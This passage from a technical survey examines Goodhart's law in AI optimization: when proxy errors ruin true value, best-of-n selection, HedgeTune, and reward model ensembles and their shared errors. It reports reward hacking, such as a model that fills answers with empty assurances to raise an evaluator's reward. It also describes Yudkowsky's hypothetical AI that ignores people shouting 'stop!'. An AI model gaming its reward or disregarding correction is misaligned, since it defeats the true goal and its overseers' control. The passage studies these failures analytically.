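Thomas and Kwa had acknowledged from the start that the independence of V and X is a strong assumption. Ambitious plans tend to have larger effects, good or bad, and are also harder to evaluate, so V and X both vary more among them. But a formal proof may be both excellent and easy to check. They advise anyone who plans to have a person or another model rate an AI's proposals to have at least one of three things: evidence that the rater's errors are light-tailed, a reason to think that training differs from simply selecting high ratings, or an explanation of why the dependence between V and X will help.

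A commenter on the post thought this was too generous to the model. People usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy that works in ordinary conditions stops working elsewhere. For example, a competent judge sensibly assesses ordinary research proposals but could be helpless against one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The commenter didn't expect the resulting error to behave at all like independent noise.

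Another commenter objected to the word "catastrophic", since an outcome as good as no optimization only leaves everybody where they started. A developer might even find the theorem reassuring, as a proof that the worst case does no harm. The reply was that the term echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network completely loses one skill while learning another. Alignment training that left a model no better aligned than before would also be a serious failure, and for a very capable system even a random outcome might be disastrous. This reply is reasonable for a system that was already dangerous, but the commenter is right that for an ordinary language model the theorem describes wasted effort rather than damage.

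The encouraging theorem can also fail without independence. In a footnote, *Catastrophic Goodhart* returns to the example in which only options within one point of the average V have errors. It says that the average V of the options that pass tends to zero as the threshold rises, but the limit is 1. Among the options with errors, those with a V near 1 need the smallest errors to pass, and this advantage grows with the threshold. The average V of the options that pass is 0.57 at a threshold of 10 and about 0.96 at 100.

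V still stops rising after the correction. Light-tailed errors are therefore not enough to keep V rising, even when the proxy is right on average at every level of V.

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives a harsher example. Options with a positive V have no error. For options with a negative V, the error is equally likely to be V² − V or its negative, so it averages zero. When the error is positive, U equals V², so an option with a V of −10 has an even chance of scoring 100. If V has exponential tails on both sides, options with a V of −10 are far more common than options with a V of 100. At a threshold of 100, the selected options have an average V of −11, and the average falls without limit as the threshold rises.

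The errors in that example are wider for worse options, so someone who measured their spread might notice the danger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where this check fails. V is never positive, and the error has the same mean (zero) and the same variance at every level of V, so testing the proxy's average error and spread would reveal nothing wrong. Only the far tail differs, and it gets heavier as V falls. Large errors follow roughly an x⁻⁴ law when V is 0 and an x⁻³·¹ law when V is −9, approaching x⁻³ as V falls further. Hard enough optimization still drives the average V to minus infinity, because the selected options come from wherever the tail is heaviest.

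El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that such tails arise when an algorithm changes the people or markets it acts on. In a deliberately simple simulation, a recommender system chooses content for a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system has already shown. The test used to choose among systems assumes that the user's original taste carries ten times as much weight as it does. Across 100,000 candidate systems, test score and true satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The best system achieved a satisfaction of 56,539, but the one with the highest test score achieved only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't offer the simulation as compelling evidence about real platforms, but it shows how a modest mistake about feedback can lead to choosing a very poor system even when test scores correlate highly with true satisfaction.

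### Strong, weak and benign

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Adrien Majka and El-Mhamdi look for results that hold without independence. They sort the possible outcomes by what happens to V as the threshold rises and by whether U and V stay correlated among the selected options.

| Outcome | Average V under heavy optimization | Correlation among selected options | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
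| No Goodhart effect | Approaches its maximum | Stays positive | V has a heavier power-law tail than X |
| Benign | Approaches its maximum | Falls to zero | V and X are normal and independent |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Not part of the definition | X has a heavy tail, is independent of V, and V is light-tailed |
| Strong | Approaches its minimum | Not part of the definition | Large errors occur mainly where V is low |

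The terms have slightly different meanings in the 2024 paper, where El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law strong as soon as the correlation turns negative. By that definition, the law can be strong when the error is independent and follows a power law, even though V only returns to its average.

Majka and El-Mhamdi first let V and X be jointly normal with any covariance. If V varies more than X does, the outcome is always benign, and for large thresholds

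E[V | U > t] ≈ t × (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / Var(U).

The numerator is the covariance of U and V, so the formula also covers errors that vary more than V. In that case it gives the same condition as Garrabrant's counterexample on Arbital, that V rises when U and V are positively correlated and falls when they are negatively correlated. Dependence can change the effect even when both tails are light, so their summary that it doesn't is too broad. In the example where only mediocre options have errors, all the tails are light, yet V never averages more than 1 in the limit. The particular form of dependence protects V in the normal case, and that form stays the same all the way into the tails.

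Their second case produces the strong outcome. V is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1 and a minimum of zero. With one choice of their parameters, X has the same x⁻³ tail as in the tables above, but large errors now occur mainly when V is close to zero. If V and X were independent, the average V of the selected options would return to 1 under heavy optimization. With the dependence, it shrinks like t⁻³ as the threshold t rises, and is about 0.000008 at a threshold of 50. V and X each have the same distribution either way, so a developer could not predict the outcome by examining them separately.

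This case also reverses the usual advice about tails, because a lighter error tail makes the average V fall faster. If the error's tail is x⁻⁵ instead of x⁻³, the average V shrinks like t⁻⁵, and a very large error is even stronger evidence that V is near zero.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* uses these results to argue that the strong outcome is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under heavy optimization. Its reasons are that the favourable outcomes need narrow conditions that real errors are unlikely to meet, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. But the harmful constructions are narrow too, because each gives the worst options the heaviest tails or the largest errors. The theorems show which errors ruin V, but not how common those errors are.

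A discussion of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* reached the same impasse. One participant argued that when errors depend on V, the result depends mostly on how good the most overrated outcomes are, and that an outcome people have overrated by 10 trillion points doesn't sound especially good. The other replied that without independence "we can predict effectively nothing". For language models, at least, researchers can sample many answers, score them with both a proxy and a better judge, and examine the most overrated ones.

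## Choosing the best of many answers with a reward model

Best-of-n sampling is the closest practical counterpart to Yudkowsky's selection argument. It does not train the policy, so any loss of true value comes from selection alone.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, relate the method to the winner's curse, treating the highest-scoring answer as the winning bid. They take the comparison from auction research and don't cite the Arbital page.

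### An average over ranks

Give each answer a rank u, the share of the starting policy's answers that score below it, and let Q(u) be the average true value of answers at that rank. Best-of-n makes an answer of rank u n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before, so the average true value of the chosen answer is

A(n) = ∫ Q(u) × n u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

With one answer, every rank has the same weight. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that with 64 answers, about half the weight lies above the 99th percentile. A reward model could therefore rank 99% of answers well and still choose badly. Standard tests average over all ranks, so a defect confined to the top 1% would barely affect their results.

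This formula depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score, or replacing it with its logarithm, leaves the chosen answer unchanged. A heavy-tailed distribution of scores can therefore be a problem for training with a KL penalty, where the size of an extreme reward counts, but it is not a problem in itself for best-of-n. The result of best-of-n depends on how good the highest-ranked answers are.

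Gui and colleagues also work out what one more answer adds:

A(n+1) − A(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

A new answer changes the choice only if it outscores the best one so far. For any rank u, the first n answers all fall below u with probability uⁿ, and the new one lands above it with probability 1 − u. The product of these probabilities is largest at u = n/(n + 1), which is 0.99 for the hundredth answer (n = 99). Whether that answer helps therefore depends mostly on whether Q is rising or falling around the 99th percentile.

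### How often the true value can turn

Khalaf and colleagues say reward hacking occurs when there is some n beyond which the average true value is always lower than it was at that n, even though the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. They call the largest such n the hacking threshold. "Largest" must be a slip, because every later n on a falling curve also qualifies, and they use the term for the n where the true value peaks.

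In the toy example, the true value of an answer at rank u is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), which rises until the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero at the top. If this value is scaled so that its maximum is 1, a single random answer is worth 0.19 on average. The average true value of the chosen answer peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13 answers, falls back to 0.19 with 156, and is only 0.03 with 1,000.

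Their main theorem is that for any bounded true reward, the average true value either moves in one direction as n grows or has exactly one turning point. The curve can therefore take four possible shapes: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise (which they call "reward grokking"), and steady decline.

The theorem is too strong as stated. Suppose answers are ranked by the reward model, and their true value is 0 in the lowest tenth, 2 from the 10th to the 90th percentile, 1 from the 90th to the 99.9th, and 2 in the top 0.1%. The average true value of the chosen answer is 1.70 with one answer to choose from, 1.79 with two, 1.05 with forty and 1.99 with 5,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The proof takes a result about how averaging affects the sign changes of a fixed function and applies it to a function that changes with n, the number of answers.

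Gui and colleagues prove that the curve A(n) can't have more turning points than Q(u). If the true value rises with rank and then falls, A(n) has at most one peak, because a larger n gives the falling part more weight relative to the rising part. In that case, once another answer stops helping, no later one will help, and the user can safely stop.

It is uncertain how often Q turns only once in practice. A developer usually averages over many prompts, and Gui and colleagues note that the average curve can turn several times if easy prompts peak early and hard ones peak late.

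### Finding the peak with HedgeTune

HedgeTune is Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing n. It finds the point where the slope of A(n) is zero:

∫ Q(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n−1) du = 0.

The middle factor is negative for low ranks, which lose weight as n grows, and positive for high ranks, which gain weight. At the solution, the value gained equals the value lost. The method converts a sample of proxy scores into ranks, solves the equation numerically and rounds n to a whole number.

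The developer needs both the true score and the proxy score of every answer in the sample. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting the true scores once, for calibration, from a stronger model that is too expensive for everyday use. Any mistakes this model makes will carry over into the chosen n. The equation can also have more than one solution if the curve turns more than once. A developer who has the paired scores can avoid that problem by calculating the whole curve and choosing the n at its highest point.

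HedgeTune can also tune two variants of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n picks one of the n answers at random, favoring high scores by an adjustable amount. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

The researchers first tested these methods on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They used a reward model's scores as the true value and built a proxy that agreed with those scores except at the top, where it ranked the summaries in reverse. Even when only the top 5% were reversed, a well-tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n when choosing from about 50 or more answers.

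They then trained proxies with 44 million parameters on the preferences of a gold model, using between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. The true value more often rose and then fell when they had reversed a quarter of the training labels or trained the proxy on fewer comparisons. In runs with this rise and fall, tuning found the peak. In other runs, the true value fell from the start, so the best choice was not to select at all. In a few runs, the true value recovered late, after falling or staying flat.

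Tuned soft best-of-n reached about the same peak true value as best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Its advantage was that the true value then stayed nearly level as the user drew more answers. Khalaf and colleagues describe no test of the chosen settings on new prompts, so the gains in practice could be smaller.

### Three outcomes when the true value is bounded

In many applications V has a maximum. For example, no answer to a mathematics problem can be better than correct. Gui and colleagues analyze this case, assuming the error X is independent of V. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right (V = 1) and half are wrong (V = 0). An answer that scores 10 is then either right with an error of 9 or wrong with an error of 10.

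If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the answer is almost certainly right. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1, an error of 9 is only 2.7 times as likely as an error of 10, and the ratio is the same at any higher score. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the ratio falls towards 1 as the score rises. The table uses Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom as the heavy-tailed example.

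| Score of the answer | Chance it is right, normal error | Chance it is right, Laplace error | Chance it is right, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 50 | Nearly 100% | 73% | 52% |

As n grows, the winning score rises, so the relevant row is further down the table. With normal errors, the chosen answer's value eventually reaches the best possible value, though very slowly. With Laplace errors it levels off, and with heavy-tailed errors it falls back to the average for a random answer. In the heavy-tailed example, the best n is only 11.

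One formula covers all three outcomes. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of the error's probability density falls, per point, at very high errors. The average true value of answers with extreme scores approaches

E[V e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)].

The formula gives the highest possible V when λ is infinite, as for normal errors, and the ordinary average when λ is zero, as for heavy-tailed errors. Laplace errors give a result in between. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the average error is 0.1, λ is 10 and the formula gives the plateau of 0.90 that El-Mhamdi and Hoang found.

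Normal and Laplace errors also never make A(n) fall as n grows, whatever the distribution of V. Gui and colleagues prove this for every independent error whose log density never curves upwards. For any other error density, some mix of good and bad answers makes the true value fall as the score rises over part of its range.

### When the worst options have the widest errors

Yudkowsky's ten actions don't fit this scheme because their errors depend on their true values, but Gui and colleagues' result on unequal errors covers them. Suppose each answer's error is normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation that depends on the answer's true value V. As n grows, the true value of the chosen answer approaches the value of V with the largest standard deviation. If that value is below average, selection eventually does worse than choosing at random, even with normal errors.

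In Yudkowsky's example, the actions worth −$20 have the widest errors. As the number of actions of both kinds grows, the average true value of the chosen action therefore approaches −$20, compared with −$5 for a random choice. In this limit, his claim that the search will favour the regions with the worst estimates holds exactly.

The width of the error outweighs the true value because of how the normal distribution falls off. The log probability of a score s from an option with value V and error width σ is, apart from a small term,

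−(s − V)²/(2σ²) = −s²/(2σ²) + sV/σ² − V²/(2σ²).

At high scores the s² term dominates, and it depends on σ but not on V. An estimate of $30 is ten standard deviations too high for a good action but only half a standard deviation too high for a bad one, so an action with that estimate is about 10²⁰ times as likely to be bad as good.

Unequal errors can help or hurt selection, depending on which options are hardest to judge. If the best options have the widest errors, the same theorem implies that selection will find them.

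*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* reaches the same conclusion independently for right and wrong answers. If both kinds have normally distributed scores and the wrong answers' scores vary more, accuracy falls to zero as n grows, even if right answers score higher on average. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring right one at roughly

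n = exp[(m₁ − m₀)² / (2(s₀ − s₁)²)],

where m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the right answers' scores, and m₀ and s₀ those of the wrong answers' scores.

For one reward model on grade-school mathematics, right answers had a mean score of 4.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.4, while wrong answers had a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of about 2.3. With these values, the formula gives about 280 answers. If the wrong answers' standard deviation were 2.0, it would give about 250,000. Such a small difference is easy to mismeasure, and real scores are only roughly normal, so the formula is more useful for explaining a fall than for predicting when one will happen.

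### Tests on simulated and real answers

Gui and colleagues first checked their theory in 162 synthetic settings, combining nine kinds of error, six correlations between U and V, and three distributions of V. Each setting had 20,000 sets of up to 512 candidates. In the 54 settings where V was evenly spread, normal and Laplace errors never produced a clear fall, while the four heaviest-tailed errors produced one at every correlation. A higher correlation delayed and softened the fall. With the heaviest tail, raising it from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 answers to 32 and cut the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30.

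Twelve further settings had normal errors of unequal width. In six of them, the errors were widest for the worst options, and the true value fell in four of those six. The largest fall was 1.94 on a scale where the average option was worth 0 and the best 1.73, so selection ended up worse than a random choice. In another of the four, the proxy still ordered 83% of pairs correctly. These simulations confirm the mathematics, but they can't show which errors real reward models make.

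A language model wrote 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and in a larger set of grade-school problems. Four reward models scored the answers. When given both the question and the answer, none of them produced a statistically clear fall in accuracy.

The one clear failure came when the Tulu-3 reward model was given only the answers to the MATH-500 problems. Accuracy peaked at 4 answers and was 0.06 lower at 256, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.09. The missing question alone doesn't explain this, because the fall shrank to 0.008, which could be chance, when the researchers kept the usual conversation format and replaced the question with a note that it had been omitted. In the failing test, they had presented the answer as if it were the user's message. The reward model's training data probably contained little like that, which would fit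 Gao and colleagues' view that proxies fail on unfamiliar inputs.

The broadest test used public pools of 32 answers per prompt from four language models. It covered five tasks (mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions) and 13 reward models, making 65 pairs of task and reward model. For each pair, Gui and colleagues subtracted the accuracy of all 32 answers from that of the four highest-scoring ones, and called the difference the tail excess. It was negative in only six pairs, all in programming.

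Most of these six reward models are poor examples of a good measure that fails under strong selection. Given a correct program and an incorrect one, four of them preferred the incorrect one more than half the time, so an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed the problem. With three of those four, picking the highest-scored of 32 answers was clearly less accurate than picking one at random, by 0.08 to 0.17. Only Eurus-RM-7B showed a statistically clear rise and fall in accuracy, which peaked at two answers and was 0.06 lower at 32.

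One of the clearly harmful models was Starling 7B-alpha, whose scores Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso had judged probably light-tailed. They had examined it on general chat rather than programming, but the result shows how little can be inferred about the quality of the top answers from the shape of the score distribution. The wrong programs that scored highest tended to look polished. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more often included a description of what the function does.

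The outcome also depended on which language model wrote the programs. Eurus's top-scoring programs were 13 percentage points more accurate than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 13 points less accurate when Claude 3 Haiku did. An n that is safe for one language model may therefore be harmful for another.

### Capping the number of answers

Gui and colleagues used the tail excess to decide whether to cap n. They split the prompts into two halves and calculated the tail excess on one half. If it was negative, they capped n at the value that gave the best accuracy on that half. Otherwise, they kept n at 32. They then measured the effect on the other half.

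In the six failing pairs, the caps raised accuracy by an average of 0.092 over always using 32 answers. Averaged over all 65 pairs, the gain was 0.0085, because most pairs needed no cap. A soft form of selection, tuned on the same data, did about as well.

The tail excess predicted where a cap would help with a score of 0.98, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The share of pairs that the reward model ordered correctly scored 0.97, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But the tail excess also indicates roughly which values of n are at risk.

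Both the excess and the cap require answers labelled right or wrong. *Best-of-Tails* doesn't need these labels because it adjusts the selection rule for each prompt to the shape of the proxy's scores. Gui and colleagues found that a simple measure of the spread of the top scores predicted harm worse than guessing, at 0.36. They couldn't run the full *Best-of-Tails* method on these pools, so this is only indirect evidence against it.

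### What a finite pool can't rule out

Failures look much more common when researchers examine problems one at a time and draw more answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* used pools of 10,000 answers for 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. In 71% of cases, right answers had higher scores on average, but wrong answers' scores varied more. If scores are normally distributed, this pattern eventually makes accuracy fall as more answers are drawn.

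Yet average accuracy was still rising at 8,192 answers. With one reward model of 1.7 billion parameters, it rose from 0.33 at 32 answers to 0.37 at 8,192. Accuracy fell from 0.16 to 0.04 on the subset of cases that showed reward hacking, but gains on the other cases outweighed this loss. Some of the declines in that subset may be due to chance, because the result of choosing among 8,192 answers from a pool of 10,000 depends heavily on the few highest-scoring answers in the pool.

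A small n also can't reveal a rare defect. Suppose two reward models rank answers equally well except in the top 1 in 10,000. Gui and colleagues prove a bound on how far their results can differ, which for accuracy is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

This is 0.3 percentage points at 32 answers and 63 points at 10,000. More generally, whatever curve a developer observes up to a given pool size, some other reward model would have almost exactly the same curve up to that size, but its curve would then return to the value of a random answer. A tiny share of heavy-tailed errors among otherwise normal ones is enough to cause this.

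One of the heavy-tailed errors in the simulations, Student's t with 30 degrees of freedom, is very close to normal. With this error, the true value was therefore still rising at 512 answers, although the theory guarantees that it eventually falls. Because of this, Gui and colleagues advise developers never to extrapolate a rising curve beyond the size of their pool.

This proves that a later fall is possible, not that it is likely. By the same arithmetic, such a defect would almost never affect the choice for a user who never draws more than 32 answers. For such users, the public pools are reassuring on the four tasks without failures, at least when the answers come from similar language models.

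Tests that stop at 32 answers are much weaker evidence about heavier optimization. Best-of-32 moves a policy by only 2.5 nats, while Gao and colleagues went up to about 10 nats with best-of-n and much further with reinforcement learning. On the illustrative curve from their experiment, the true value peaks at about 150 answers, so a test that stopped at 32 would have shown only the rise.

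## Can the system's own uncertainty protect it? Reward model ensembles

Before developers can cap the number of answers, they have to check some answers against the true value. An AI that could identify where its proxy was unreliable could avoid those places without such checks. On Arbital, Yudkowsky considers the obvious way to build one: have the AI treat U as an estimate of V and improve the estimate as it learns. He agrees that designers would want this, but they would have to define "treat U as an estimate of V" formally, and he expects a powerful search to exploit any mistake in that definition too.

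### The target, the estimate and the true value

Since U is the AI's current estimate of T, the formal target that its designers gave it, the proxy's error has two parts:

U − V = (U − T) + (T − V).

Learning shrinks the first part but not the second.

Suppose designers define T as whatever a panel of doctors would approve after reading the AI's summary of a treatment. As the AI gains experience, it predicts the panel's decisions better, so U approaches T. If the doctors tend to approve treatments when the summary leaves out side effects, the AI will learn that too, and it will choose worse treatments as its predictions improve.

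### Why caution might not be enough

One proposal relies on moral uncertainty. The AI spreads its probability over many possible utility functions and avoids options that might be very bad under some of them. If T is a procedure that learns from labelled examples, the AI should notice when it has few examples relevant to an option and avoid that option. The designers would then have some protection even in cases they forgot to mention.

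This works only if the AI is uncertain about T wherever U is far above V. Yudkowsky argues that a wide search will find the exceptions. The AI may underestimate its uncertainty about T, or it may know T very well in a place where T is wrong.

Both problems can arise in his example of ten actions, where five are worth $10 with an error of $2 and five are worth −$20 with an error of $100. A cautious agent that subtracts three standard deviations of error from each estimate picks a bad action only about 0.3% of the time. But if it wrongly believes the error on one bad action is $10, it picks that action about 29% of the time.

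Suppose the agent judges all its errors correctly, but T assigns $50 to one of the bad actions and the agent knows this to within a dollar. It will pick that action almost every time. Extra caution makes the choice more certain, because the penalty mainly lowers the scores of the other actions. Yudkowsky thinks this failure is especially likely once the AI has learned more and has correctly become less uncertain about T.

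He gives an example in which designers define human values by reference to human brains. A young AI knows little about brains, so it is very uncertain about T. It treats human behaviour as evidence and listens when people warn it that killing the housecat is bad. Later, it scans a human brain with molecular nanotechnology and learns exactly what T recommends, which is to feed people heroin, because according to the definition that is what brains want most. People shout "stop!", but the AI already has all the information the definition requires, so the shouting doesn't change its estimate.

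For example, suppose people are nine times as likely to shout at a plan that is bad according to T as at one that is good. If the AI starts with even odds, a shout raises its probability that the plan is bad to 90%. If the scan has already lowered that probability to one in a million, a shout raises it to only nine in a million. The AI reasons correctly in both cases. T was wrong from the start, but before the scan the AI's ignorance kept it away from the plans that T was most wrong about.

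Designers could choose a T that even a superintelligence can't become sure about. But if nothing the AI observes is strong evidence about T, neither is shouting. They could instead rely on the AI's aversion to risks it can never resolve, if its hypotheses include something close to V. Yudkowsky worries that an AI cautious enough never to underestimate the danger might never act.

The ten actions show how this could happen if doing nothing is worth $0. An agent that subtracts six standard deviations still picks the misjudged bad action about 21% of the time, yet it rates the best good action barely above zero, so a slightly more cautious agent would usually do nothing. Programmers who found this caution inconvenient might switch it off in cases that seemed safe. The search would then exploit any mistake in their definition of a safe case.

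### Marking down answers that divide the reward models

Researchers have tested a simpler kind of caution with ensembles, which are groups of reward models trained separately on the same task. If one model overrates an answer, the others may not, so disagreement among them is a sign that the score is unreliable.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on comparisons that a gold model had labelled, as in the 2022 experiment. The five used the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. The researchers combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus w times the variance, where w is the strength of the penalty.

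The table applies these rules to three invented answers, with w = 0.5, the value that worked best for best-of-n sampling in the experiment.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Answer that one model overrates | 2, 2, 2, 2, 9 | 3.4 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Answer that all five overrate | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |

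Of the first two answers, the mean ranks the overrated one higher, while the other two rules rank the good one higher. All three rules rank the answer that every model overrates above both.

If at least one model doesn't overrate a given answer, the minimum score is no higher than V, so an answer with a minimum score of 3 is worth at least 3. The model that doesn't overrate can differ from answer to answer. If every model overrates an answer, its minimum score is above V.

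Coste and colleagues drew up to 12,500 answers per prompt, reaching a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. They used both clean labels and labels with 25% reversed to imitate disagreement between human judges. With the minimum or the variance penalty, they saw no fall in the gold reward. The mean also prevented a fall with clean labels but led to overoptimization with noisy ones. At 12,500 answers, ensembles beat the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

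In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization without stopping it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, which made the final policy considerably worse.

The researchers also tracked how much the models' scores differed during training. With noisy labels, the variance between scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximized the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. The policy had evidently been moving towards answers that some of the models scored too highly, and the penalty mostly prevented this. Ensembles of four and five models did about equally well, and noticeably better than ensembles of three.

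### Mistakes that every model makes

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preferences. They suspected that models with the same pretraining, the initial training on general text, would make the same mistakes, so they pretrained a language model five times with different seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained five reward models from each pretrained model, giving 25 per task and size.

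On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on pairs of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time.

Ensembles of five reward models did better when the models had different pretraining than when they shared it. Judged by a larger reward model, best-of-n summaries beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time with different pretraining, 87.3% with shared pretraining and 85.3% with a single reward model. The rule for combining the models' scores mattered less. The mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives, unlike in the experiment by Coste and colleagues.

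Reinforcement learning still exploited mistakes that all five reward models made. In a dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data were lists, so the raters had shown no preference for lists. After the policy was trained against the ensemble, about half of its answers were lists. In a summarization task, the policy's summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original. When the researchers rewarded factual consistency instead, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

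According to Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles estimate uncertainty well for cases near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data. The policy moves into that region, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Shared mistakes would also help explain why Coste and colleagues got better results, since their gold model was itself a reward model and may have made some of the same mistakes as the ensemble.

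Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the limit mathematically. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a part that all J models share and an independent part of its own. Then

variance of the mean score's error = Var(shared) + Var(own)/J,

expected disagreement = Var(own) × (J − 1)/J.

Averaging more models reduces their individual errors but not the error they share. If the individual and shared errors each have a variance of 0.5, the total error variance is 1 for a single model, 0.6 for the average of five, and 0.505 for the average of a hundred. The shared error doesn't affect how much the models disagree, so with five models the expected disagreement is 0.4 whether the shared error's variance is zero or 50.

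They also prove that no calculation on the scores alone can reveal a shared error. Suppose five models all give long answers two extra points. The scores would be the same whether long answers really are two points better or all five models overrate them by two points. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence about V or further assumptions.

Models that appear different can still share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models as judges on 1,000 items and found that together they provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. About half of these shared mistakes were false reports of a contradiction.

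In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) study a policy trained on an ensemble's mean score with a KL penalty. They prove that as the ensemble grows, the policy's true value approaches that of a policy trained on V itself, provided the models' errors average out to zero. The gap shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the square root of the number of models. If the models share a bias, the policy instead approaches one trained on their biased average.

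Even the favourable result guarantees little when the KL penalty is weak, because the constant in the bound can be as large as e^(2B/λ)/λ, where B is the largest possible size of a score and λ is the strength of the penalty. For B = 1 and λ = 0.1, the constant can be nearly five billion.

### The method in 2026

Recent work has reduced the compute these methods need and clarified how they relate to each other, but it has not produced a rule that deals with errors all the ensemble members share.

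Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three ways of combining scores from one formula. They imagine an adversary that gives more weight to the models with low scores, but pays λ for each nat of KL divergence from equal weights. The cautious score is then

U = −λ log(average of e^(−Uᵢ/λ)),

where Uᵢ is the score from model i. A very large λ gives the mean, and a λ near zero gives the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ. For simplicity, they set λ equal to the strength of the KL penalty, which removes the need to tune w separately.

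The formula also shows when the variance penalty is too harsh. For the answer that one model overrates in the table above, λ = 1 corresponds to w = 0.5. The full formula gives this answer a score of 2.2, between the minimum and the mean, while the variance penalty gives it −0.5, which is below every model's score.

A more serious problem is that a few models give only an imprecise estimate of how much their scores vary. Hahami and colleagues point out that, with normally distributed scores, a variance estimate from five models has a typical error of about 71%. About one answer in 57 would have an estimated variance below a tenth of the true variance. Among 12,500 answers, roughly 220 would escape most of the penalty for this reason, making the search more likely to select them. This is a small version of Yudkowsky's worry that search will find the places where an AI underestimates its uncertainty.

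Measuring the variance precisely takes many models, which requires a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reduced the compute needed by giving one network three separate scoring layers. This design matched the gold reward of a full ensemble of three models. But the three scores come from the same network, so by Eisenstein and colleagues' reasoning they probably share many errors.

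Other methods estimate uncertainty with a single model. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a reward model to predict a range of scores, adjust the width of the range on held-out data, and give less weight to answers with a wide range. On one dataset, the model explained 79% of the variation in ratings for the half of the answers it was surest about, compared with 56% for a model tested on a random half. These experiments measured only prediction, not what happens to a policy during training. The held-out data come from the original distribution, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the ranges may become unreliable when the policy moves far from it.

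Tests under optimization give mixed results. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalized unfamiliar answers, which raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 71.5% to 81.1% with 512 answers to choose from. On harder reasoning problems, accuracy still fell from a peak of 18.5% to 11.0%. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) combined disagreement between models with disagreement between human raters and reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%, though in simple decision tasks and simulated robots, not language models.

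Afrin and Shihab compared several rules for combining five judges' scores to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school mathematics problems. Selecting by the mean score gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time. Using the minimum score or an uncertainty penalty gave one 10.8% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy was on average 2.8 percentage points higher with five judges than with one. It was low throughout because a very small language model wrote the answers, and only 41% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32.

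A training experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) shows more clearly how an ensemble can fail. The experiment rewarded a language model according to how confidently an evaluator said its mathematical answers were correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model filled its answers with empty assurances that they were the only logical conclusion.

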